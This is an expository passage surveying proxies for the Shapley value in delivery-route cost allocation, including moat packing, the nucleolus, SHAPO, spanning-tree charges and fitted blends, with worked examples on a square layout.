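Aziz and colleagues call their layouts "extremely degenerate" and do not expect real deliveries to lie along a straight line or in a symmetrical box. This is a fair defence for the extreme layouts, since few trucks deliver to nineteen customers at one address, but it is less convincing for milder versions. A route with a shopping centre on one side of the depot and a single petrol station on the other is ordinary, and moving the shops a few hundred metres apart hardly changes either the Shapley value or the depot shares. Routes that pass one stop on the way to another are even more common. Aziz and colleagues themselves use such a case, with customers at 100 and 105 km, to argue for the Shapley value. The shortcut distance would charge the newcomer at 105 km for all 210 km.

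Simulation is needed to show how often ordinary routes resemble these layouts and how large the errors are for a typical stop. The results will depend on the maps and the number of stops. Points scattered evenly over a square rarely form one tight cluster with a single stop opposite, so depot distance should look more accurate on them than on a route that serves a shopping street and a few outlying farms. In the first layout, the lone stop pays a fifth of its Shapley share under depot distance when there are ten stops, and a fifteenth when there are thirty.

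## Using a rule built to satisfy coalitions: moat packing

Moat packing starts from groups of stops, whereas the rules of thumb treat each stop separately. It is designed to find an allocation in the core, where no coalition pays more than the cost of serving it alone. When the core is empty, it allows a limited overcharge.

The core can be empty even on a simple map. *On approximately fair cost allocation in Euclidean TSP games* (Faigle, Fekete and colleagues, 1998) constructs an example with six stops, the smallest number for which this can happen. In one version, three stops lie 1 km from the depot in directions 120 degrees apart, and three more lie in the same directions but only 200 m out. A truck can serve the four stops in any two directions with a 3.73 km tour. There are three such groups of four, and each stop belongs to two of them. If no group is charged more than the length of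 its own tour, the six stops together are charged at most half of 3 × 3.73 km, or 5.60 km. The shortest tour through all six is 5.65 km, so at least one group has to be overcharged.

### Moats, nesting and the charge

A moat is an empty band of constant width that separates a group of stops from the depot. A truck that serves anyone in the group must cross the band on the way in and on the way out, so the group has little reason to object to paying for twice the width. Faigle and colleagues compare moats to the fare zones of Hamburg's public transport, except that moats are drawn according to where the customers are. A University of Waterloo web page credits the picture to Michael Jünger and William Pulleyblank (1993).

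Write $w_S$ for the width of the moat around coalition $S$. A linear programme, meaning an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, makes the total width as large as possible:

$$\max \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq N} w_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{S \text{ separates } i,j} w_S \leq d_{ij} \ \text{ for all } i,j \in N \cup \{0\}, \qquad w_S \geq 0.$$

A coalition separates two places if it contains exactly one of them. Under the constraint, the combined width of all the moats between two places cannot exceed the distance between them.

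The programme has a variable for every coalition, but a solver need not list them all. Every linear programme is paired with a second one, its dual, which has the same optimal value. Here, each coalition corresponds to one constraint in the dual. The solver can start with a few of these constraints and repeatedly search for another that its current solution violates. Each search is fast, and the calculation took Aziz and colleagues at most 5 seconds for routes of 10, 20 and 30 stops.

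The solution may contain moats that cross, such as one around stops 1 and 2 and another around stops 2 and 3. There is always an equally wide solution that is nested, meaning that any two groups with moats are either disjoint or one inside the other. Aziz and colleagues find one using a procedure from *Allocating Cost of Service to Customers in Inventory Routing* (Özener, Ergun and Savelsbergh, 2013). Where two moats cross, the procedure subtracts the smaller width from both and adds it to each of the moats around the two parts that the groups do not share. In the example, width moves from $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ to $\{1\}$ and $\{3\}$. The procedure can take exponential time in theory, but took a fraction of a second in their experiments.

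Each stop then pays an equal part of every moat around it:

$$x_i = 2 \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{w_S}{|S|}.$$

The equal split is a choice. Faigle and colleagues show that their guarantee holds however the members of a group divide their moat. For a proxy, though, the equal split has a particular justification. Suppose the only costs were the moats, so that serving a coalition $S$ cost

$$\hat{c}(S) = 2 \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} w_T,$$

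twice the width of every moat with a member of $S$ inside it. Each moat is then a separate cost that falls due as soon as anyone inside it takes part. The stops inside are interchangeable and those outside are dummies, so the Shapley value splits each moat equally and, by additivity, adds up the parts. The moat charges are therefore the exact Shapley value of $\hat{c}$, and their error as a proxy comes entirely from the difference between $\hat{c}$ and the true cost $c$.

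### How much a coalition can be overcharged

Any tour that serves $S$ crosses all the moats counted in $\hat{c}(S)$ twice, so $\hat{c}(S) \leq c(S)$. The members of $S$ pay at most the full price of those moats, so they never pay more than $c(S)$. But the total charges may not cover the cost of the route, because they add up to twice the total width of the moats. This sum equals the Held-Karp bound, a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour.

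The bound comes from relaxing the requirement that a tour either uses the road between two places or does not. The relaxed problem gives each road a number between 0 and 1, as if a truck could drive a fraction of it. The numbers on the roads at each place must add up to two, and those on the roads leaving any group of places must add up to at least two. The shortest solution to this problem can be shorter than any real tour. The relaxed problem is the dual of the moat programme, so the two have the same value when distances are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality.

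To recover the full cost, the company multiplies all the charges by $r = c(N)/HK$, where $HK$ is the Held-Karp bound. No coalition then pays more than $r$ times its own cost. Under the triangle inequality $r$ is at most 3/2, so Faigle and colleagues can guarantee that no coalition pays more than 50 per cent above its own cost. The company can instead bill the unscaled charges and absorb the shortfall, which is at most a third of the route's cost, as *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (2025) explains.

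According to a long-standing conjecture, $r$ is never more than 4/3, which would reduce the largest overcharge to a third. Faigle and colleagues prove that no allocation rule could guarantee less, using stops packed along three parallel columns of height $h$ that are very close together. A tour of two columns costs about $2h$, so if no pair overpays, all three together pay at most about $3h$, but their tour costs about $4h$.

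The conjecture was still open in November 2026, even for the special case in which distance is the number of edges along a path in a graph. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) lowered the limit for that case from 1.4 to 89/64, or about 1.391. In the general case, the limit has fallen below 3/2 by an amount too small to matter to a delivery company. *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant*, a reference page on the problem, lists it as $3/2 - 2.18 \times 10^{-34}$, and *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026) raises the subtracted amount to about $2.06 \times 10^{-30}$.

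Short routes have a much better guarantee. *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP* (Cook, Hougardy and Petrich, 2026) computes the largest possible ratio for every size up to 14 places. It is 19/16 for 11 places and 17/14 for 14. These counts include the depot, so no coalition pays more than 19 per cent too much on a route of ten stops, or more than 22 per cent too much on a route of thirteen. Typical maps have even lower ratios. Faigle and colleagues cite constants that put $r$ at about 1.013 for large numbers of random points in a square. A company that has found its shortest tour can also calculate $r$ for that route instead of relying on the worst case.

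### Many optimal packings on one square

In the square with sides of length $a$, a packing can have a moat of width $x$ around each near stop, one of width $a-x$ around the far stop, and another of width $a-x$ around all three stops. Each side of the square crosses two moats whose widths add up to $a$. The total width of the moats is $2a$, which is half the length of the tour, so no packing can have a greater total width.

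Only the diagonals restrict $x$. The one from the depot to the far stop crosses two moats of width $a-x$, so $2(a-x) \leq \sqrt{2}a$. The one between the near stops crosses two of width $x$, so $2x \leq \sqrt{2}a$. Every $x$ between $0.293a$ and $0.707a$ is therefore optimal. The far stop pays for its own moat and a third of the outer one, which gives it a cost share of

$$\frac{2(a-x) + \tfrac{2}{3}(a-x)}{4a} = \frac{2(a-x)}{3a}.$$

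| Width $x$ | Each near stop's share | Far stop's share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.293a$ | 0.264 | 0.471 |
| $0.396a$ (matches the Shapley value) | 0.299 | 0.402 |
| $0.500a$ | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $0.707a$ | 0.402 | 0.195 |

So the same programme on the same map can overcharge the far stop by 17 per cent or charge it less than half of what it should pay. When $x$ is above $a/2$, the programme charges the least to the stop that is most expensive to serve.

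The solver is unlikely to return the good value by chance. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programmes, returns a corner of the set of optimal solutions. This set has three corners: the two ends of the range, and a solution with crossing moats. In the crossing solution, the moats around $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ have width $0.414a$, and those around each stop and around all three have width $0.293a$. The nesting procedure that Aziz and colleagues use turns this solution into the packing with $x = 0.707a$, which is one end of the range, so the far stop's share is either 0.195 or 0.471. Another equally valid nesting step would move the width to the overlap $\{2\}$ and the union $\{1,2,3\}$, which turns the crossing solution into the packing at the other end.

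A range of optimal widths remains even if the far stop moves slightly and the sides have different lengths, so the square's symmetry is not the cause. Longer routes probably leave more freedom in choosing the widths, because a nested family on $n$ stops can have up to $2n-1$ moats, whereas a tour that matches the bound fixes only $n+1$ sums of widths, one for each leg. Some maps have a unique optimum because other distances also bind.

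A tie-breaking rule would make the proxy well defined, but Aziz and colleagues do not give one. Their scores for moat packing, and for the fitted blend that uses its shares, may therefore depend partly on their solver. *A Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithm for the Asymmetric Traveling Salesman Problem* (2017) offers one possible rule, which picks the optimal solution with the smallest sum of $|S| w_S$ because that solution is easy to nest. In the square this sum is $4a - 2x$, so the rule selects $x = 0.707a$, the packing furthest from the Shapley value. Choosing the most even widths instead gives $x = a/2$ and charges all three stops the same amount. A tie-break chosen for mathematical convenience therefore needs testing with the rest of the proxy.

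### Core allocations as estimates of the Shapley value

Moat packing has an advantage over the rules of thumb because it takes account of which stops lie close together. If the roads form a tree, with no loops, the truck must drive each stretch of road twice to serve any stops beyond it, and the packing surrounds all those stops with a moat as wide as the stretch is long. In that case, $\hat{c}$ equals $c$ for every coalition, and the moat charges equal the Shapley value. All four layouts tabulated in the previous section are trees, including the one on which the alternative cost avoided method fails.

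When the distances do not form a tree, the programme makes $\hat{c}(N)$ as close as possible to $c(N)$ but does not account for how well $\hat{c}$ fits smaller coalitions, although the Shapley value depends on them too. In the square with $x = 0.293a$, $\hat{c}$ is right for every coalition except the two near stops together, for which it gives $2.586a$ instead of $3.414a$. The far stop therefore appears to add $0.828a$ too much when it joins last. This happens in a third of the orders, so its charge is $0.276a$ too high.

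An allocation can also lie in the core and still be far from the Shapley value. Every packing in the table gives a core allocation, and the core of this game allows the far stop to pay anything from $0.586a$, the cost it adds when it joins last, to $2.828a$, the cost of its own trip. When the Shapley value lies outside a non-empty core, a rule that always produces core allocations cannot match it. A company must then choose between an accurate estimate of the Shapley value and charges that give no group of customers a reason to leave.

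A non-empty core does not guarantee that the moats cover the tour. In the six-stop map, moving the inner stops out to about 340 m makes the core non-empty, but the widest packing still falls short. Faigle and colleagues give a core allocation for this map that the moats alone do not produce. They also mention a study of random maps with up to ten stops, in which moat charges did far better than rules based on spanning trees and relative distance. That study tested the rules for overcharging coalitions, not for closeness to the Shapley value.

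### The nucleolus and the Banzhaf value

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, also protects coalitions, and it needs no tie-breaking rule. A coalition $S$ saves $c(S) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i$ by staying in the group. The nucleolus makes the smallest saving as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on until only one allocation remains. It lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

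As a proxy, the nucleolus has the drawback that it depends on the costs of all coalitions, just as the Shapley value does. Some methods generate only the constraints they need, but they have been practical only up to about twenty participants. The nucleolus also concentrates on the coalitions with the least to gain, whereas the Shapley value averages over all of them. In the square, it charges each near stop $1.293a$ and the far stop $1.414a$, which gives shares of 0.323 and 0.354. Simple depot distance comes closer to the Shapley value. The nucleolus can also lower a participant's charge when a coalition containing that participant becomes more expensive. Young proved in his 1985 paper on monotonicity that, with five or more participants, any rule that always stays in a non-empty core must sometimes do this.

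The Banzhaf value resembles the Shapley value much more closely. It also averages marginal costs, but it gives every coalition of the other participants the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. In the square, the averages are $1.146a$ for each near stop and $1.561a$ for the far one. They add up to $3.854a$ instead of $4a$, so the company has to scale them. The resulting shares, 0.298 and 0.405, are closer to the Shapley value than those of any rule of thumb in the previous section. However, the scaling distorts parking fees, as it does under the re-routed margin.

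The agreement may not hold on longer routes. With twenty stops, 98 per cent of the coalitions a stop can join have between 5 and 14 members, so the Banzhaf value gives almost no weight to what the stop adds to a nearly empty truck. The Shapley value gives a weight of 1/20 to what it adds to an empty truck, while the Banzhaf value gives that about one in half a million. In the earlier layout with nineteen stops at one address and a lone stop opposite at the same distance, a stop at the shared address adds to the cost only when none of its eighteen neighbours is on the route. The scaled Banzhaf value therefore charges the lone stop more than 99.99 per cent of the bill, about twice its Shapley share. Calculating the Banzhaf value exactly also takes the same $2^n$ coalition costs as the Shapley value, so it saves no work.

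## Replacing the cost function with one that is easier to evaluate

Several proxies keep the Shapley formula but replace the cost function $c$ with an easier one, $\hat{c}$, as moat packing does in effect. The Banzhaf value, by contrast, keeps the cost of every coalition and changes the weights in the average. Some choices of $\hat{c}$ reduce the sum over all $2^n$ coalitions to a short formula, while others only make each coalition's cost quicker to find.

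By additivity, the charges of such a proxy are the true Shapley values plus the Shapley value of the error $\hat{c} - c$, treated as a game of its own. Suppose $\hat{c}$ overstates the cost of a single coalition by an amount $e$, and that this coalition has $t$ of the $n$ participants, with $t < n$. Its members then pay too much by a total of

$$\frac{e}{\binom{n}{t}},$$

divided equally among them, and the other participants pay too little by the same total. Here $\binom{n}{t}$ is the number of coalitions of size $t$. With twenty participants, an error of 10 km in one stand-alone cost moves 500 m of charges, whereas an error of 10 km in one coalition of ten moves about 5 cm. There are 184,756 coalitions of ten, however, so errors that keep favouring the same participants can still add up.

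### The runway formula

In 1973, Littlechild and Owen described a cost function for which the Shapley value takes almost no work. An airport needs a runway long enough for the largest aircraft that uses it. If $C_i$ is the cost of a runway for aircraft $i$, a coalition costs as much as its most demanding member, $c(S) = \max_{i \in S} C_i$. Number the aircraft from the least demanding to the most, and set $C_0 = 0$. Then

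$$SV_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{C_k - C_{k-1}}{n-k+1}.$$

Each term is the cost of one stretch of runway divided by the number of aircraft that need it. Suppose three aircraft need runways costing \$6 million, \$10 million and \$15 million. All three share the first \$6 million equally, the two larger ones split the next \$4 million, and the largest pays the last \$5 million alone, so the charges are \$2 million, \$4 million and \$9 million. Averaging each aircraft's added cost over all the joining orders gives the same charges. For example, the smallest aircraft adds \$6 million when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its average is \$2 million.

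Littlechild and Owen divided the cost among landings, so a busy airport has thousands of participants, but this hardly lengthens the calculation. If the three types make 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 landings, the first stretch costs \$600 per landing, the second adds \$800 for the two larger types, and the third adds \$2,500 for the largest. The landing fees for the three types are therefore \$600, \$1,400 and \$3,900.

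Stops along one road from the depot form the same game, where $C_i = 2d_{0i}$ is the length of the round trip to stop $i$. Most delivery routes are not straight lines, so the next two proxies extend the formula to the plane in different ways.

### Keeping the order of the full tour

The delivery game is hard partly because each coalition has its own shortest tour. *Computing the Shapley Value for Ride-Sharing and Routing Games* (Levinger, Hazon and Azaria, 2020) considers vehicles that must keep to a fixed order. A shared taxi, for example, might drop off injured or elderly passengers first, or follow the order in which people arrived. If somebody is absent, the vehicle skips that address and keeps the rest of the order. Duygu Yengin had conjectured in 2012 that the Shapley value for such routes could not be computed efficiently. Levinger and colleagues refuted this by showing that most of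 the distances cancel out.

For a truck that is free to change its order, the same calculation is a proxy, which they named SHAPO (Shapley Approximation based on a Prioritized Order). The company finds the shortest tour through all the stops and assumes that the truck would serve every smaller group in that order too. Number the stops along the tour, and let both 0 and $n+1$ stand for the depot. The replacement cost is

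$$\hat{c}(S) = \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\, u_{ij}(S),$$

where $u_{ij}(S)$ is 1 if the truck drives directly from $i$ to $j$ and 0 otherwise. By additivity, it is enough to find the Shapley value of each $u_{ij}$, multiply it by the length of the leg, and add up the results.

If two stops have $b$ other stops between them on the full tour, the truck drives the leg directly connecting the two only if both are present and the $b$ others are absent. Only these $b+2$ stops affect whether the truck drives that leg, and they can join in any order.

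- An end stop creates the leg if it joins second and the other end stop joined first. This happens in a fraction $\frac{1}{(b+1)(b+2)}$ of the orders, which is the end stop's share of the leg.
- A stop in between removes the leg if it joins third, after both end stops. This happens in a fraction $\frac{2}{b(b+1)(b+2)}$ of the orders, so the stop's share is $-\frac{2}{b(b+1)(b+2)}$.

If one end of the leg is the depot, that end is always present, so only the stop at the other end and the $b$ stops in between matter. The end stop creates the leg if it joins first among these $b+1$ stops, so its share is $\frac{1}{b+1}$ of the length. A stop in between removes the leg if it joins second, right after the end stop, so its share is $-\frac{1}{b(b+1)}$ of the length.

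When $b$ is at least 1, the shares of a leg add up to zero, because the full tour does not include it. When $b=0$ they add up to 1. The charges therefore add up to the length of the full tour without any scaling. Like the Shapley value, SHAPO charges a parking fee only to the stop that causes it.

A route of twenty stops has 190 possible legs between stops and 40 to or from the depot, so the calculation uses 230 distances instead of about a million shortest tours. The calculation also works if a road is longer in one direction than in the other.

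The table shows the shares for the earlier square, where the depot is at one corner and the tour visits stops 1, 2 and 3 in order.

| Leg | Length | $b$ | Stop 1 | Stop 2 | Stop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to 1 | $1.000a$ | 0 | $1.000a$ | | |
| Depot to 2 | $1.414a$ | 1 | $-0.707a$ | $0.707a$ | |
| Depot to 3 | $1.000a$ | 2 | $-0.167a$ | $-0.167a$ | $0.333a$ |
| 1 to 2 | $1.000a$ | 0 | $0.500a$ | $0.500a$ | |
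| 1 to 3 | $1.414a$ | 1 | $0.236a$ | $-0.471a$ | $0.236a$ |
| 2 to 3 | $1.000a$ | 0 | | $0.500a$ | $0.500a$ |
| 1 to depot | $1.000a$ | 2 | $0.333a$ | $-0.167a$ | $-0.167a$ |
| 2 to depot | $1.414a$ | 1 | | $0.707a$ | $-0.707a$ |
| 3 to depot | $1.000a$ | 0 | | | $1.000a$ |
| Total | | | $1.195a$ | $1.609a$ | $1.195a$ |

These are the exact Shapley values, but the square is an easy test. When distances are the same in both directions, SHAPO is exact for any three stops, because a round trip through one or two stops has the same length in either order and the company has already found the best order for all three.

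### When the fixed order is exact and when it fails

SHAPO is exact whenever the order of the full tour is also a best order for every smaller group. This holds if the depot and all the stops lie on the edge of a convex shape, such as a ring road around a city, or if the roads form a tree. On a tree, a truck following a shortest tour drives each stretch of road once in each direction, and skipping stops cannot make it drive any stretch more often. SHAPO therefore gives the runway formula for stops along one road, and it is exact on all four of the layouts where the simpler rules failed.

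A company can also check its own map for a condition that guarantees the tour order is best for every group of stops. The condition is that, for any four places A, B, C and D in tour order, the distance AC + BD is at least as great as both AB + CD and AD + BC. Kenneth Kalmanson published the theorem in 1975. For twenty stops and a depot, there are 5,985 sets of four to check.

The fixed order can overstate a coalition's cost when a stop lies inside the loop. If a fourth stop is at the centre of the square, the shortest tour has length $4.414a$, and the truck can visit the centre between the two corners of any side. If the planner chooses the side between the depot and stop 1, the fixed order puts the centre first. This adds $0.414a$ when stop 2 is absent, because the truck should visit the centre between stops 1 and 3. It also adds $0.414a$ when stop 3 is absent, because the truck should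 visit the centre on its way home from stop 2. The costs of all other coalitions are right.

| Stop | Shapley value | SHAPO | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.181a$ | $1.250a$ | +6% |
| 2 | $1.526a$ | $1.457a$ | −5% |
| 3 | $1.181a$ | $1.112a$ | −6% |
| Centre | $0.526a$ | $0.595a$ | +13% |

Stops 1 and 3 add the same amount to every coalition, yet stop 1 is charged 12 per cent more than stop 3. If the tour had visited the centre between stop 3 and the depot, the two charges would have been swapped. So SHAPO can break the symmetry property when several tours are equally short, and a customer could reasonably complain about a charge that depends on which tour the software returned.

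In 2019, the same three researchers tested the proxy on simulated taxi rides from Toulouse airport. They drew destinations at random from a road map with 40,000 points, charged \$1 per kilometre, and simulated 100 rides for each group size from three to nine passengers. The average gap between SHAPO and the Shapley value was 1.8 per cent of the Shapley value for three passengers, 4.7 per cent for six and 5.9 per cent for nine. Over all sizes, the average gap was 19 cents on a fare of about \$5, and the largest gap within a ride averaged 43 cents. There was an error even with three passengers because the taxi doesn't have to return to the airport, so the length of a two-passenger trip depends on who is dropped off first.

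Nine passengers are far fewer than the stops on a full delivery truck. The tests also assumed that the given order was the shortest. The researchers conjectured that a nearly optimal order would do almost as well, but did not test this. Levinger, Hazon and Azaria (2021) report in *Efficient Computation and Estimation of the Shapley Value for Traveling Salesman Games* that, for round trips, the proxy outperformed the best earlier methods.

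SHAPO's charges must add up to the length of the tour, so a faulty implementation is easy to spot. *Fair Pricing Mechanisms for Demand Steering* (Vedzhhi, 2024), a master's thesis, lists SHAPO charges that total 11,524 on a tour of length 3,915, so its poor scores for SHAPO are probably unreliable.

### Shared distances on a plane

Popescu and Kilby (2020) also started from the runway formula, but they did not keep an order. On a single road, the trips to two stops share the stretch up to the nearer one. On a plane, two straight trips may share no road at all, but one truck still saves distance by combining them:

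$$s_{ij} = d_{0i} + d_{0j} - d_{ij}.$$

On a single road, this saving is exactly the round-trip length of the shared stretch. Popescu and Kilby treat the saving as a shared distance in every case.

With three stops, the true Shapley value of stop 1 is

$$SV_1 = 2d_{01} - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{12} + s_{13}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\min(s_{12}, s_{13}, s_{23}).$$

The earlier breakdown of the charges in the square followed the same pattern. The last term contains the smallest of the three pairwise savings because a tour can realise only two of them, and the shortest tour leaves out the smallest. The simpler of Popescu and Kilby's two approximations uses only the distances that stop 1 shares, so its last term contains $\min(s_{12}, s_{13})$ instead. This is wrong only if $s_{23}$ is the smallest of the three, in which case the charge is too high.

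The approximation overcharges exactly one stop on a typical map of three stops, and in the square that is the far stop. The two near stops save only $0.586a$ by sharing a truck, while either one saves $1.414a$ by sharing with the far stop. The approximation charges the far stop $1.886a$ instead of $1.609a$, or 17 per cent too much, and is exact for the near stops. The charges total $4.276a$, and scaling them down to $4a$ gives the far stop a cost share of 0.441 instead of 0.402. SHAPO doesn't need scaling because it applies one cost function to all the stops, whereas this method in effect uses a separate runway cost function for each stop.

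Popescu and Kilby proved that the overcharge with three stops is never more than a third of the true value. Their extreme case has one customer 1 km from the depot and two others 1,000 km away. At \$1 per kilometre, the near customer pays about \$1.33 instead of just over \$1, which is still less than the \$2 a separate trip would cost. On 100,000 random maps with three stops, the overcharge averaged about 5.4 per cent for the affected stop and rarely exceeded 15 per cent. Since the other two stops have no error, the average over all stops is about 1.8 per cent.

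These error figures do not apply to longer routes, where many more groups of stops share distances. Vedzhhi explains that the second approximation accounts for more of these overlaps and is more accurate, but takes longer to compute.

### Charging along a spanning tree

A minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects a set of places, is much easier to find than a shortest tour. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the possible connections from shortest to longest and adds each one unless it would close a loop. Vedzhhi charges customers while building this tree and uses the charges as a proxy for the delivery game.

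Each stop starts with an obligation of 1. When $k$ stops have been joined into a group that is not yet linked to the depot, each stop's obligation is $1/k$, since the group needs only one link, which its members share equally. When the group reaches the depot, the obligations fall to zero. A stop's share of each new connection is the connection's length times the fall in the stop's obligation.

In Vedzhhi's example with four customers, the shortest connection has length 2 and joins customers 3 and 4. Their obligations fall from 1 to 1/2, so each pays 1. The next connection has length 4 and links the pair to the depot, so each pays another 2. Customer 2 then pays 5 for its own link to the depot, and customer 1 pays 7 for a link to customer 3. The charges for customers 1 to 4 are 7, 5, 3 and 3, which add up to 18, the length of the tree.

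The thesis describes these charges as the Shapley value of the spanning tree game, in which a coalition's cost is the length of the shortest network that connects it to the depot. The thesis's own test with five equally spaced customers on one road shows that this is incorrect. In that test, a coalition's network must reach its farthest member, so the game's Shapley value follows the runway formula.

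| Customer, from the depot outwards | Shapley share | Spanning tree share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.257 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.457 | 0.200 |

The charges are the Shapley value of a game whose costs are easier to compute. In this game, the distance between two places is the length of the longest single connection on the path between them in the tree. On the road, every connection has the same length, so in this game serving only the fifth customer costs no more than serving only the first. Vedzhhi considers such a layout unlikely in practice. But the fault is more general, because the rule ignores how far a stop is from the depot once a chain of short connections leads there. It also charges all three stops in the square the same amount, although none of them lie on a common road.

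Close neighbours often have similar Shapley values, and the rule captures this. On one of the thesis's maps, it gives two neighbouring customers a share of 0.128 each, and their Shapley shares are 0.126 and 0.108. But it gives a third customer on the same map 0.216, nearly three times the Shapley share of 0.074.

A truck's route cannot branch as a spanning tree can, so Vedzhhi also tested a version that produces a single path by rejecting any connection that would give a place more than two neighbours. The last connection closes the loop, and the customers share its length in proportion to their distance from the depot.

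Vedzhhi compared both versions with Shapley values estimated from 5,000 random joining orders, using maps of random points that Aziz and colleagues published. The table gives the root mean squared error of the cost shares. The last two columns show this error divided by the average cost share, $1/n$.

| Stops | Tree | Path | Tree, relative | Path, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 37% | 31% |
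| 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 45% | 39% |
| 35 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 48% | 44% |

The thesis notes that the errors fall as routes get longer, but this is only because each stop's share of the bill gets smaller. Relative to the average share, both versions become less accurate.

Both versions were more accurate on routes where the truck does not return to the depot, with errors of 0.029 and 0.025 for ten stops. On a real set of 90 customers in and around the Dutch province of North Holland, with driving times instead of distances, the errors were between 0.003 and 0.004. A typical error there is still about a third of the average share, which is 0.011.

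The unscaled charges should not go on a bill, because they may not add up to the length of the tour. On one map with twenty stops and a tour of 3,915, the tree charges total 2,977 and the path charges total 4,604. A company that knows the length of its route can scale the charges to that length.

### Sampling with approximate tours

The proxies so far avoid going through coalitions altogether. Aziz and colleagues also tested one that still draws random joining orders and averages the marginal costs, but measures each coalition with the method of Christofides instead of finding its shortest tour. The method has four steps:

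1. Find the minimum spanning tree of the depot and the stops.
2. Take the places where an odd number of tree connections meet, and join them in pairs so that the added connections are as short as possible in total.
3. Every place now has an even number of connections, so a truck can drive each of them exactly once and return to the depot.
4. Follow this circuit, but skip places that the truck has already visited.

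The method's 3/2 guarantee under the triangle inequality follows from these steps. Removing one leg from the shortest tour leaves a network that connects every place, so the spanning tree cannot be longer than the tour. Taking alternate legs of a tour through only the odd places splits it into two sets of pairs, and the shorter set is at most half the length of the shortest tour. Skipping places in the last step adds no length.

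The replacement saves a modest amount of time. With 300,000 random orders, Aziz and colleagues needed about 2,500 seconds for twenty stops, compared with about 4,500 when they found the shortest tours exactly. Thirty stops took about 40,000 seconds, or 11 hours. With ten stops, the replacement saved no time because an exact solver finds such short tours just as fast.

The guarantee on tour lengths does little to limit the error in marginal costs. In the square with a stop at its centre, the four steps can give the shortest tour, $4.414a$, or one of $4.828a$, depending on which circuit the truck follows in the third step. The longer tour is only 9 per cent too long. But the method finds the exact length of the tour of the three corners without the centre, $4a$, so with the longer tour the centre stop appears to add $0.828a$ when it joins last, twice the true $0.414a$.

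On longer routes, a much smaller error is enough. Let the shortest tour before a stop joins have length $L$, and let the stop add $m$. If the method overstates the first tour by a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ and the second by $\varepsilon_2$, the estimated marginal cost is

$$(1+\varepsilon_2)\,m + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)\,L.$$

The second term multiplies the difference between the two errors by the length of a whole tour. Suppose a tour of nineteen stops is 380 km long and the twentieth stop adds 8 km, which is about normal for random points in a square with sides of 100 km.

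| Error before joining | Error after joining | Estimated tours | Estimated marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 399.0 and 407.4 km | 8.4 km |
| 3% | 5% | 391.4 and 407.4 km | 16.0 km |
| 5% | 3% | 399.0 and 399.6 km | 0.6 km |
| 6% | 3% | 402.8 and 399.6 km | −3.2 km |

All these tours are well within the 50 per cent that the guarantee allows. In the last row the stop appears to make the route shorter, which is impossible under the triangle inequality. SHAPO cannot produce this error, because adding a stop to a fixed order never shortens the tour.

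Averaging over many orders largely cancels errors that are unrelated to which stops are on the route. Overstating every tour by the same percentage would raise all charges by that percentage and leave the cost shares unchanged. The remaining error comes from stops that tend to make the approximate tours worse whenever they are present, and drawing more orders doesn't remove it.

This proxy is slow, but it is the easiest of the four to adapt. Gückel and Fontaine point out that approximations designed for a single travelling salesman tour do not transfer to other routing problems. With several trucks of limited capacity, for example, a smaller group of customers may need to be divided differently among the trucks, so there is no single visiting order to keep. A company can still sample joining orders and calculate each coalition's cost with its own planning software, if the software is fast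 enough to run many thousands of times.

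## Fitting a proxy to instances that have been solved exactly

A fitted proxy gets its formula from examples, whereas the proxies described so far use formulas derived in advance. A researcher computes the Shapley value on many small instances, describes each participant by features that are quick to calculate, and fits a model that predicts the Shapley value from those features. For a new route, the company calculates the features, applies the model and scales the predictions by a common factor so that they add up to the known total. The slow calculation happens only once, before the company starts using the proxy.

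Fitting a proxy to solved instances can work only if similar instances have similar Shapley values. They do in a delivery game on a plane. Moving a stop by 1 km changes the length of any shortest tour by at most 2 km, because only the two legs at that stop change. The stop's marginal costs, and therefore its Shapley value, change by at most 2 km. Another stop's marginal cost can change by up to 4 km, but only in the half of the orders in which the moved stop joins before it, so its Shapley value also changes by at most 2 km.

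*Shapley value approximation via machine learning in cooperative games for traffic equilibrium* (Passacantando, Gnecco and Sanguineti, 2025) uses a similar argument for road networks. The participants are roads, and a coalition's value depends on drivers' total travel time when only those roads are open. The paper proves that a road's Shapley value changes at a bounded rate as traffic demand changes, so a neural network with enough units can match it as closely as desired. In a test with five roads and 31 training points, the average error was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points of the total value. The fit was worst around sharp spikes, where there were few training points. *On the approximation of the Shapley value via machine learning* (Gnecco, Hadas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of smoothness to justify fitted values. These models cover one network at different levels of demand,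 but a delivery company needs a model that works on new maps.

### A blend of depot distance and moat packing

Aziz and colleagues built the simplest fitted proxy for delivery routes. They had four candidate inputs: the cost shares from depot distance, shortcut distance, the re-routed margin and moat packing. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, attributed 98 per cent of the variance to a single direction, so they chose a linear formula. They then scored each candidate separately. Depot distance scored 1.00, moat packing 0.63, the re-routed margin 0.49 and the shortcut distance 0.03. They kept the top two, and the fit gave

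$$\text{share}_i = 0.579 \cdot \text{depot}_i + 0.318 \cdot \text{moat}_i + 0.009.$$

The reasons for this choice are fairly weak. The 98 per cent describes how closely the candidates vary together, not how well they predict the Shapley value. Scoring the candidates separately can also select two that carry much the same information. Aziz and colleagues left out the other two candidates to avoid overfitting, but this was a small risk with 1,070 maps for each route length from 4 to 20 stops, or more than 200,000 stops in all. Vedzhhi later tried more flexible combinations of proxies, including decision trees and random forests.

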